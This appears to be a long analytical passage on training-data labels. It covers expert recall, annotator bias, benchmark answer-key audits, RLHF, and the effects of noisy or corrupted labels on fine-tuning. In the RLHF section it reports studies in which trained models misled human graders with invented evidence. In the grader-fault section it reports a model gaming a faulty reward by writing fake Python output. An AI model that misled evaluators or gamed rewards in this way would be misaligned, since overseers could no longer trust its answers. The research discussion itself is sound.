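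These misses had a different cause from those of the journal reviewers. Salton (1986) explains that the system matched words in the text, and that users could add synonyms to widen a search. Nobody would read a relevant letter that used none of the chosen words, because the search would not return it. The test is therefore weak evidence of how carefully lawyers read. It matters for labelling because an annotator with a very long document will also rely on keyword searches, and may be just as confident that the results are complete.

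Blair and Maron estimated recall by sampling. Suppose a search of 40,000 documents, the size of their collection, returns 200 relevant ones. Evaluators then judge 1,000 documents drawn at random from the rest and find that 20 are relevant. That is 2% of the sample, so the search missed about 800 relevant documents and its recall is about 20%.

This method works much less well for contradictions because they are rare among the possible pairs of statements. If the set of contracts with 1,999,000 pairs contained ten contradictions, a random sample of 1,000 pairs would have only a 0.5% chance of including any of them. An evaluator would need to judge about 200,000 pairs on average to find one. Planting errors avoids this problem but only measures recall for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

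### Subtle bias

Contradictions have the advantage that readers can usually settle disagreements about them by looking again. Even so, Cole and colleagues had to make some judgements about the heart failure report. They originally counted as discrepancies certain results that the report failed to mark as statistically significant, but their paper's reviewers persuaded them that most of these did not meet the team's definition. The team also could not agree on which discrepancies were the most serious.

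Almost every case of possibly biased wording can call for judgment, which helps explain why the trained experts who labeled the BABE dataset reached an agreement score (alpha) of only about 0.4. In the sentence "The minister finally admitted that the scheme had failed," a critic of the minister may find "finally admitted" accurate because the failure had been obvious for a year. A supporter may find it loaded because "said" would have conveyed the same fact without suggesting guilt. Both have read the sentence carefully, and they may agree on every fact about the scheme.

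The label then depends on who is on the panel. Suppose that 70% of the minister's supporters would mark the sentence as biased, but only 20% of the critics would. A panel of two supporters and one critic, deciding by majority vote, would call it biased 57% of the time. With two critics and one supporter, the figure drops to 26%. Hiring more annotators does not remove the disagreement, since a thousand supporters would almost certainly vote that the sentence is biased and a thousand critics would almost certainly vote that it isn't. A developer could balance the panel by party, by country or by something else, but each choice could produce a different label.

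Bias by omission is even harder to detect, because a document can be unfair as a whole even if every sentence in it is fair. To say that a key point is missing, a reader needs a view of what a fair account would include. An economist and a trade union official who read a 300-page report on a factory closure might each list ten missing points and have only two in common. Their combined list would have 18 points, but it would have no natural end because another reader could always add more.

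A developer can distinguish missed passages from disagreements by adapting the procedure that the four scientists used for discrepancies. Annotators first search alone, and then each judges every passage that anyone marked. If an annotator accepts a passage that a colleague found, the annotator had probably overlooked it. If the annotator still rejects it, the two disagree about what bias is. The second round should be private, so that nobody gives way to a more senior colleague. For passages that remain in dispute, the developer can record the share of annotators who called them biased instead of forcing a yes or no.

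## What are expert labels worth once models match the experts?

Experts may still be the best annotators a developer can hire even if they miss most of the errors in a long document. But on shorter questions with definite answers, models now often do better than experts, so a developer who pays a specialist to answer one may get a worse answer than the model would have given for a few cents.

### Experts and models on GPQA

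Researchers released GPQA in 2023 to test models on questions that a web search would not settle. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions. Other people with PhD-level training in the same field agreed with the reference answer 65% of the time, according to Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for a public collection of model tests. Their score rises to 74% after discounting clear mistakes identified in retrospect, according to LabIndex, an online catalogue of benchmarks. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34% with unrestricted web access, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

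The outsiders' low score suggests that the questions require expertise. But if the reference answers are right, the experts' score means that an expert answering each question once would have supplied a wrong label about a third of the time.

Models have since overtaken both groups. On the 198-question Diamond subset, Inspect Evals recorded 92.9% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025, against 69.7% for experts. LabIndex puts the experts at 81.3%, but by June 2026 the best model had reached 94.1%. Hiring more experts would not easily close the gap. If three experts, each right 69.7% of the time, answered every question and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority would be right about 78% of the time.

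It is also unclear how much room for improvement is left. LabIndex cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8% of the Diamond questions, or about 16, may be invalid. The best model got 12 wrong, so a model that scored a few points higher might only be reproducing the question writers' mistakes.

### An audit of physics benchmarks

When a strong model disagrees with a reference answer, either may be wrong. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists settle such disagreements on six benchmarks. Three of these, UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, use existing kinds of exercises and exam problems. Experts wrote new questions for the other three: the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a broad test of specialist knowledge; CMT-Benchmark, on condensed matter theory; and CritPt, on research-level physics.

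The team ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on 502 questions from four of the benchmarks, allowing one attempt per question on two benchmarks and up to five on the others. They kept the 250 questions on which the original grader, an automatic program or a model, had rejected every attempt. Physics PhD students first checked whether each question was well posed and its reference answer correct. If either check failed, they recorded a benchmark error. Otherwise they compared the model's answer with the reference answer, allowing for different ways of writing the same thing. If the two matched, they recorded a grader error. They counted only the remaining cases as model errors.

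| Benchmark | Rejected questions | Faulty question or reference answer | Grader's mistake | Model's mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLE, physics part | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

So 238 of the 250 apparent errors, or 95%, were not the model's. Some of the faults are easy to see once someone points them out. One HLE question asked for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ, and its reference answer was −√2, which is impossible because neither quantity can be negative. The question's writer had the right formula but made an arithmetic error at the end, and the model's answer of 2 − √2 was correct. PHYBench's grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same value. A PRISM-Physics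 question asked for an electron's time of flight but gave no distance or timing data.

The team then scored the models again with a common grader. For GPT-5.6-Sol, the average accuracy per attempt changed as follows:

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLE, physics part | 202, then 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, then 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
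| CritPt | 70, then 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| PHYBench | 100, then 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, then 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100, then 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |

The scores before and after come from different sets of questions, which matters a great deal for HLE. The auditors looked only at questions that the model had failed, and the team dropped the 86 that they judged faulty. The model had already answered 104 of the remaining 116 acceptably at least once during the audit run. The original score of 47.3% on 202 questions is about 95 correct answers per attempt. If all of those had been among the 116, the score on that set would have been 82% before any corrections. The rise to 78.7% is therefore fair only if the 86 questions should have been removed, and the new score adds no evidence that they should have been.

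The CMT-Benchmark result is stronger. Specialists reviewed all 50 questions, whether or not the model had failed them, and found faults in 30. They repaired 29 and dropped one, so the two scores cover nearly the same questions, and both used the same grader. A repair can still make a question easier, for example by stating an assumption that a good physicist would have had to supply. Ansari and colleagues only corrected reference answers and added what a question needed to have a unique answer, but deciding what is needed takes judgement.

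CritPt's official reference answers are not public, so the auditors derived their own for 56 of the 70 questions. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% against these answers before any questions were repaired, compared with 32.3% on all 70 in the official evaluation. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of this gap to differences in evaluation, which is plausible given what happened on PHYBench. But without the official answers, outsiders can't check whether the auditors or the official evaluation was right on a given question. Ansari and colleagues also report that Anthropic separately had experts correct 31 of CritPt's problem statements, and that its model Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%.

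### Medical answer keys

The evidence on medical exams comes from a model's judgement of the answer keys. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) gave 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks to twelve language models. All twelve were marked wrong on 107 questions, and on 94 of those at least eight chose the same answer. The reference answers to these questions may be wrong, or the models may have learned the same mistakes from overlapping training data.

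In a follow-up audit, Claude Opus 5.5 judged 612 of the reference answers without seeing the twelve models' answers. Every objection then went to a second review, with instructions to defend the published answer.

| Questions | Number audited | Objections upheld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All twelve models were wrong | 107 | 65 |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 |
| All twelve models were right | 60 | 0 |

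Only 19 of the 65 upheld objections in the first row concerned a wrong or outdated reference answer. The other 46 concerned questions that were ambiguous or flawed, or that had another equally defensible answer. Removing all 125 disputed questions raised every model's score by two to three percentage points and hardly changed the models' ranking.

No clinician confirmed these objections. The auditor raised none on the questions in the third row, which all twelve models had answered "correctly", but this doesn't show that the auditor was accurate, because one with the same misconceptions as the models would also have raised none. Another part of the paper offers a little human evidence. A veterinarian reviewing the automatic grading of 50 written answers also flagged two of the reference answers, which is too few to estimate an error rate.

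### When physicians write the answers

Four-option multiple-choice questions are a narrow test of whether a model can replace an expert. The best models scored 94.7% on US medical licensing questions, while human experts scored 87%. But when Nananukul and Kejriwal hid the options and asked for a written answer, the twelve models' average score on three of the benchmarks fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Physicians would presumably score lower without the options too, but the paper doesn't report physician scores for written answers.

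In 2025, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to build HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic medical conversations with about 48,000 grading criteria. It compared models' replies with those that physicians wrote on their own and those that physicians edited from a model's reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians could improve the answers of models from September 2024, while answers they wrote unaided scored lowest. By April 2025, OpenAI's newer models, o3 and GPT-4.1, were outscoring the physicians, and editing no longer improved the models' answers.

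This comparison may be unfair to the physicians. OpenAI pointed out that doctors do not normally write chat-style replies, so the format may suit a model better. A long list of criteria also favours a long answer, so a physician who sensibly writes three sentences will miss many of the criteria. The grader was GPT-4.1, one of the models in the comparison, although OpenAI found that it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

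A later test, HealthBench Professional, was harder for the models. Doctors produced about a third of the examples by deliberately looking for weaknesses in the models, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives a score of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in that product. Physicians scored 43.7 with unlimited time and internet access, so lack of time can't explain their lower score. OpenAI also ran this test, and it was launching the product at the time.

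When an expert's demonstration is worse than the model's own answer, training on it pushes the model toward the worse answer. Suppose physicians spend half an hour answering each of 1,000 questions, beat the model on 200 and do worse on the rest. Training on all 1,000 demonstrations would then teach the model worse answers to 800 questions. To keep only the 200 better ones, somebody has to compare each pair of answers, which might take another physician five minutes a pair. The 200 useful demonstrations would then require about 583 hours of expert time, or nearly three hours each instead of half an hour.

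Editing is cheaper, but even when edits bring no improvement on average, some may correct a dangerous dose while others delete something useful. A developer would want to keep the first kind, which requires someone who can tell them apart. The physicians who wrote HealthBench's criteria arguably made a more lasting contribution than those who wrote answers, because OpenAI can use the same criteria to grade each new model.

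### Graders who approve wrong answers

If experts no longer write the best answers, a developer can ask them to grade the model's answers instead, then train the model to score well on a reward model that predicts the experts' grades. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), risks making the model's answers more convincing without making them more correct.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human graders on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question with two possible answers, and a model's answer with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge whether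 a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The graders judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

For the reading task, the training signal came from a reward model trained either on ratings of similar answers or on general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. For programming, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest official tests. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because the graders in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

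After training, the graders approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers, but the models were hardly more often correct.

| Task | Graders' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

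An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than chance. The graders put in no less effort after the models were trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds, up from 540). But the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were also harder to read, so graders relied more on their own tests. In one case, a trained model's program passed every test that a grader wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the official tests but failed the grader's first test.

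The graders had only three minutes, enough to read about 750 words at 250 words a minute, or perhaps a fifth of the passage. We can infer little from the results about how well a specialist would do with several hours.

A more serious objection concerns how Wen and colleagues trained the models. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories so short during training that 86% to 88% of the reading questions became unanswerable. The reward model did not see the story at all. A model trained this way can learn only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

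When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the misleading behaviour did not appear. When they cut the story again, accuracy fell back to near chance, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, so the original result seems to have depended on the older model or its prompting as well as on the cuts. They corrected only the version of the reading task with general preferences, and they did not repeat the study with human graders. On the programming task, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, though they would be "somewhat surprised" if that explained most of the effect.

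*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team. The team said that many developers cut long inputs short, and that it had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

The critique is right that a competent developer would not train a model on questions it cannot answer, so the reading results are poor evidence about ordinary RLHF on ordinary tasks. But the second part of the reply is somewhat persuasive for tasks beyond expert ability. A grader who approves a review of a 1,000-page contract without reading the contract is in much the same position as the reward model that never saw the story. In that case the missing information is part of the task, and a developer can't fix the problem by changing a line of code. The human measurements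 are also still valid for these graders, who did approve more of the wrong answers. The programming result is probably the better guide to how often this could happen elsewhere, because most of its problems were intact and the graders could run the code.

### Experts as checkers

The physics audit is also the best evidence that experts are still worth paying. Experts wrote many of the faulty questions, and other experts found the faults. Unlike the physicians who wrote answers from scratch, each auditor had a question, a reference answer and a model's answer that seemed to conflict with it, so they knew to look for an error. They also had more than three minutes, and nobody had trained the model to win their approval.

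Their verdicts were not perfectly reliable. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 questions and disagreed on 56 (29%). A third review settled each dispute. Most of the disagreements were about whether the question or the grader was at fault, which doesn't affect how many failures are attributed to the model. Only 22 were about whether the model was at fault. If the third review had blamed the model in all 22 cases, the model would have been responsible for at most 34 of the 250 failures, so the main finding would still hold.

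A shared bias would be harder to rule out. The reviewers of these 250 questions also saw a preliminary review written by an AI system, and if it steered both of them towards the same wrong verdict, their agreement would be little evidence that the verdict was right. The procedure for CMT-Benchmark and CritPt was better in this respect because it asked each specialist to outline their own approach to the problem before reading the reference solution. But only one specialist handled each question, and 14 CritPt questions went unaudited, partly because nobody on the team had the right expertise.

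Good checkers can also catch answers that are nearly right. On one HLE question, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly worked out the numbers 48, 16 and 128. The question asked for their sum, 192, but the model added their reciprocals in all four attempts. Somebody checking only the physics might approve the answer, but anyone who rereads the question carefully can spot the mistake.

Experts may need to check a demonstration's method as well as its result. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, asked PhD-level experts to judge 300 model-written solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. One mathematics problem was to find six consecutive primes from their product, a 32-digit number. The model estimated the primes' size from the sixth root, then tried nearby primes until six of them gave the right product. That solution is fine for someone who just wants the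 primes, but it would teach the wrong thing as a demonstration of the number theory that the problem was meant to test.

The experts judged 35% of the solutions to be shortcuts of this kind, but the researchers had deliberately included many suspicious solutions, so the figure doesn't show how common shortcuts are. The automatic judge that Ren and colleagues built from the experts' principles caught only 61% of the shortcuts the experts had identified. Software can check formal proofs in mathematics, and models that point out possible faults can help with other subjects, but here the experts were still finding shortcuts that the automatic judge missed.

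The main weakness of the physics audit was its choice of questions to check. On four benchmarks, nobody reviewed the 252 questions on which the grader had accepted the model's answer. On CMT-Benchmark, by contrast, specialists reviewed all 50 questions and found faults in 30. Before the corrections, the grader had accepted at least one of GPT-5.6-Sol's four attempts on 36 of the 50. Only 20 questions were free of faults, so at least 16 of those 36 were faulty. If the specialists had reviewed only the questions the model failed every time, they would have missed more than half of the faulty ones.

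A developer can reduce this blind spot by sending experts a random sample of the accepted answers too.

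## What does a model learn from wrong or incomplete labels?

Even careful checkers miss some wrong labels, and they may accept a list that leaves out half of a document's problems because every item on it is correct. Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce these labels in the same way as good ones.

### Why the model copies the annotators' mix of answers

Suppose 100 annotators answer the same question, and 60 say yes and 40 say no. Let p be the probability that the model gives to yes. The fine-tuning sum for this question is

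60 log p + 40 log (1 − p)

At the maximum, 60/p = 40/(1 − p), so p = 0.6. A more confident model scores worse, even if yes is the right answer. The average log-probability per label is −0.67 at p = 0.6 but −0.98 at p = 0.9, because the model then gives each of the 40 noes a probability of only 0.1.

The same holds for any set of answers. Let q(y | x) be the share of annotators who would give the answer y to the request x. The average log-probability of a label is then

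Σ q(y | x) log p(y | x) = −H(q) − KL(q ‖ p), summed over all possible answers y.

The entropy H(q) measures how varied the annotators' answers are, and training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q ‖ p) measures how far the model's probabilities p are from the annotators' shares q. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so the best possible fit is p = q. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, state this result for experts who label equal shares of the data, in which case the fitted model is the average of their individual distributions.

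This assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any distribution. In a real dataset, most requests appear once with one label, so the model has to pool what it learns from similar requests. If training goes on too long, it may memorise individual labels instead, including the wrong ones.

### Scattered errors and shared errors

The temperature setting controls how a model turns its probabilities into answers. At a temperature of 1, the model above says yes 60% of the time. Near 0, it almost always says yes, its most likely answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that at a temperature of 1 the model cannot beat the best of the experts it learned from on average, because it in effect picks an expert at random for each answer. Near 0, its answer is more like the result of a vote among the experts.

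A model trained on annotators' labels can be much more or much less accurate than the annotators, depending on how their errors are distributed. Suppose that 40% of annotators answer each question correctly and the other 60% split evenly among six wrong answers. The right answer is then the most common label, with 40% against 10% for each wrong one. A model that learns this distribution gives the most common answer when sampled at a low enough temperature, so it is always right. But if the 60% share one misconception and all give the same wrong answer, a model trained and sampled the same way is always wrong, even though the annotators' error rate hasn't changed.

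Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained separate models on human games from the website Lichess, using only players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data included the moves and results but not the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on the two weaker groups reached ratings of about 1500, well above the best players in their training data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

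Much of the improvement came from a small number of positions. A weak player may play reasonably well until one serious blunder, and if different players blunder in different ways, the vote removes the blunders. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 made the model trained on the weakest group choose the move ranked best by the chess program Stockfish 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of variety in players' moves. As the rating limit rose, moves in common positions became more alike, which would leave fewer scattered errors for a vote to remove. This explanation is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues could compare moves mainly in openings and endgames, because most middlegame positions occur only once. They also caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no expert could devise. That matters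 for tasks beyond expert ability, where experts with similar training probably share many of their remaining mistakes.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, repeated the test with invented facts, which the model could not have already known. Each of 100 simulated experts knew a random 20% of the facts and held independent false beliefs about the rest. A model fine-tuned on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but only about 20% at temperature 1.

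Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real people often share misconceptions, but they found that a model can still outperform all the experts it learns from if each expert writes mostly about what they know. A cardiologist labelling medical answers should therefore leave the kidney questions blank, since a guess makes the model more likely to learn whatever non-specialists tend to believe.

### Missed inconsistencies

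Voting does not help in the same way when annotators search a document for problems, because every miss produces the same wrong label, "no problem", even if different annotators miss different inconsistencies.

Suppose annotators label 29% of the real inconsistencies "problem", about the share of major errors that BMJ reviewers found in one test paper, and label the rest "no problem". Suppose also that nothing in the text distinguishes the two groups. A perfectly fitted model then gives "problem" a probability of 0.29 for each inconsistency, so its most likely output is always "no problem". At a low temperature, its recall is zero, compared with 29% for the annotators.

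The model has still learned something useful. If annotators wrongly mark 1% of consistent passages as inconsistent, the model gives consistent passages only a 0.01 probability of being marked. A developer who has the model report every passage above 0.1 would find all the inconsistencies, including the ones the annotators missed.

Real models do not separate the two groups so cleanly, and even a low error rate produces many false alarms in a long document. The set of contracts discussed earlier has 1,999,000 pairs of statements. If the model gave 0.1% of the consistent pairs a probability above the threshold, it would wrongly flag about 2,000 pairs, and a lawyer would have to sort through them to find perhaps ten real contradictions. The developer also needs some documents with known problems to choose a good threshold.

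Pooling several readers' marks raises the probability itself. If the readers miss inconsistencies independently, the fitted model behaves as follows:

| Labels used for training | Probability of "problem" for a real inconsistency | Most likely output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reader's marks | 0.29 | No problem |
| Anything that either of two readers marked | 0.496 | No problem |
| Anything that any of three readers marked | 0.64 | Problem |
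| Anything that any of five readers marked | 0.82 | Problem |
| Only what at least two of three readers marked | 0.20 | No problem |

So three readers are enough if the developer keeps every mark, but taking a majority vote works worse than using one reader. Keeping every mark also keeps the false ones. If five readers each wrongly mark 1% of consistent passages, about 5% of those passages will carry a false mark unless someone checks the marks. Inconsistencies that are harder to notice need more readers. If only one reader in ten notices a certain kind, the developer needs seven readers for a better than even chance that at least one will notice it.

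The format of the answer matters too. Suppose a document has nine inconsistencies, and each annotator has an independent 29% chance of noticing each one and lists those they noticed in page order. The most likely complete list is the empty one, although only 4.6% of annotators (0.71⁹) would write it. But a model trained on these lists builds its answer one entry at a time. If it always picks the most likely next step, it starts with the first inconsistency, which opens 29% of the lists, and continues in order until three are left. At that point 36% of annotators would stop (0.71³) and 29% would list the next one, so the model stops. It lists six of the nine, more than twice as many as the average annotator, but always omits the last three.

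None of this helps with a kind of error that no annotator ever marks, because using 25 readers instead of one still produces no marks. The fitted probability is then no higher than for a consistent passage, so a threshold low enough to catch the error would flag the whole document. For example, all 260 readers of the heart failure report missed the impossible negative severity score. A model might recognise such an error from its pretraining, but training on the labels would teach it to say that nothing was wrong.

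Models seem to inherit omissions in practice. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) had large language models label the names of things such as people, places and diseases in text, then trained smaller models on those labels. They scored the results by F1, which combines precision and recall. In a dataset of diseases and chemicals, between 49% and 63% of the annotating models' mistakes were missed names. One annotator scored 74.2 on this dataset, a small model trained on its labels scored 71.2, and a small model trained on correct labels scored 85.4. On all four datasets, the small models stayed within about three points of their annotators.

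Merdjanovska and colleagues then tried leaving doubtful labels out of the training loss. On one dataset, they used the correct labels to find and leave out every wrong one, which worked almost as well as training on clean data. Without the correct labels, they left out some unmarked words that the model would have marked. This gained about one point on three of the four datasets and nothing on the other. The main difficulty is therefore knowing which labels are wrong.

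A developer can apply the same idea to long documents by treating unmarked passages as unknown rather than problem-free. The model would still need some passages that someone has confirmed are consistent, or it could learn to flag everything.

### True labels that lead to false answers

Even a correct label can do harm if it contains a fact the model has not learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on factual questions such as where a place is or who founded a company. Before training, they asked the model each question 170 times with varied prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then built training sets of equal size, all with correct labels but with different shares of unknown facts.

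The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it answered other questions less accurately. When every training example was an unknown fact, accuracy on new questions fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8%. On facts the model had always answered correctly before fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

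Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern in an equation:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned, and accuracy is in percent. Accuracy therefore falls by about 0.8 percentage points when the model learns unknown facts that make up another 10% of the set. It also fell on kinds of questions that were not in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model was probably learning to give answers that its own knowledge did not support.

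Later research reports similar results. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes work in which models that had learned new facts became more likely to produce the names from those facts in unrelated contexts. It also describes work in which models answered unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers their training data had given to unfamiliar questions.

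Training data could teach a model to admit ignorance. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. With the original answers, it had answered every question and got 43.0% right. False answers therefore fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%.

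These results come from one model and short factual questions, so they may not fully apply to long reviews of documents. Still, they suggest a risk in using labels from the best experts. Suppose a specialist writes that a contract's delivery schedule is unrealistic because of a port closure that the document never mentions. The label may be correct, but a model whose earlier training didn't cover the closure might learn to make up outside facts when criticising contracts.

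### Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels

To measure the effect of errors directly, researchers can corrupt a known share of good data. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reversed the labels of randomly chosen reviews, so that positive became negative and vice versa. Three models trained on the results had the following accuracy, in percent, on correctly labelled reviews:

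| Model | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed | 40% reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

In theory a low-temperature model should be unaffected, because the correct labels are still in the majority even when 40% are wrong. That is roughly what happened at 20%. At 40% the majority is thin, and real models have too little data and fit it too imperfectly to rely on it. (Llama-2's best score came with 30% of labels reversed, so differences of a few points may well be chance.)

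The same study replaced correct translations with unrelated sentences. With 40% replaced, Llama-2's score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, fell only from 52.0 to 50.4. Unrelated sentences have little in common, so no single wrong translation could outweigh the correct ones. Random wrong answers did more damage on questions about a passage, where Llama-2's score fell from 85.7 to 73.9, so randomness in the errors only partly protects a model. Typing errors in the inputs did little harm to any of the models.

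Errors that follow a rule are more worrying. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, corrupted worked solutions to school mathematics problems in 360 ways. They varied the type of error (such as multiplying instead of dividing), its place in the solution, the share of solutions affected, and whether the solution, the final answer or both were wrong. They fine-tuned a small model, OLMo-2-1B, on each version and counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. Average accuracy fell from 43.6% with correct solutions to 13.8% when every solution was corrupted. In the worst case it was close to zero.

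Reinforcement learning largely reversed the damage. When Misra and colleagues trained the models further, rewarding correct final answers, average accuracy returned to about 60% at every level of corruption. A developer who had only wrong labels like these for a task beyond expert ability could not do this, because the reward requires knowing which final answers are correct. Training on clean demonstrations may be a weaker remedy. Cho (2024) found in *Unveiling Imitation Learning* that it did not fully restore models previously trained on false answers.

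The clearest comparison of random and systematic errors comes from reinforcement learning. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on arithmetic such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and introduced faults into the automatic grader.

| Grader's fault | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Reverses some grades at random | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
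| Rejects correct answers in a certain format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Accuracy stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls to almost zero |

With the last fault, the model learned to write what looked like Python code and then made up the code's output. Adding "Certainly" did not cause similar harm, because the model could write the word and still do the arithmetic.

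The grader's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Accuracy could collapse even if the grader accepted very few wrong answers at first, because the model learned to produce more of the wrong answers that the grader accepted. A developer therefore needs to know which wrong answers graders tend to approve, as well as how many. For the same reason, it is hard to name a safe share of wrong labels. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) proposes that at least half the data should be correct, but it contradicts itself about whether 10% to 25% wrong data does noticeable harm.

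### Does fine-tuning only bring out existing abilities?

Wrong labels would matter less if fine-tuning taught the model very little. *LIMA* (2023) proposes that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. It calls this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. If so, a small set of examples would be enough, like the 1,000 used for the 65-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier.

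On this view, labels mainly have to show what kind of answer is wanted. Some experiments with mathematical reasoning support it. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that training on long solutions with wrong final answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2%, while shuffling or deleting the steps lowered it much more. Misra and colleagues fine-tuned their model on just eight three-line examples of false addition, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After reinforcement learning, it solved 69.3% of the test problems, compared with 60.7% after fine-tuning on thousands of correct solutions and 35.0% without any fine-tuning. The false sums had taught the model how to lay out an answer, and the rest of the improvement came from the rewards in reinforcement learning.

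Solutions with wrong final answers can still expose a model to a good deal of sound reasoning during training. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) examined such solutions written by models and found that most contained some correct steps. The benefit of training only on correct solutions varies. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) found practically no difference on one year's problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition (32.3% with correct solutions only and 32.5% with a mixture of correct and incorrect ones), but a 4.8% advantage for correct solutions on another year's.

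Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning affects more than style. Gekhman and colleagues varied only the facts in the training set, keeping its size and question format the same. Accuracy was 43.6% after training on facts the model had sometimes answered correctly, 40.5% after training on facts it had always answered correctly, and 37.5% after training on unknown facts. If the model had been learning only the format, the choice of facts should have made little difference. Misra and colleagues also cite work in which formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples while reasoning kept improving with more data.

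Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that the hypothesis does not define "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. Its supporters also rely on different kinds of evidence, such as how few examples a model needs or how few of its parameters have to change. A reasonable reading is that a few examples can bring out an ability the model already has, but the choice of examples still affects how well the model uses it.

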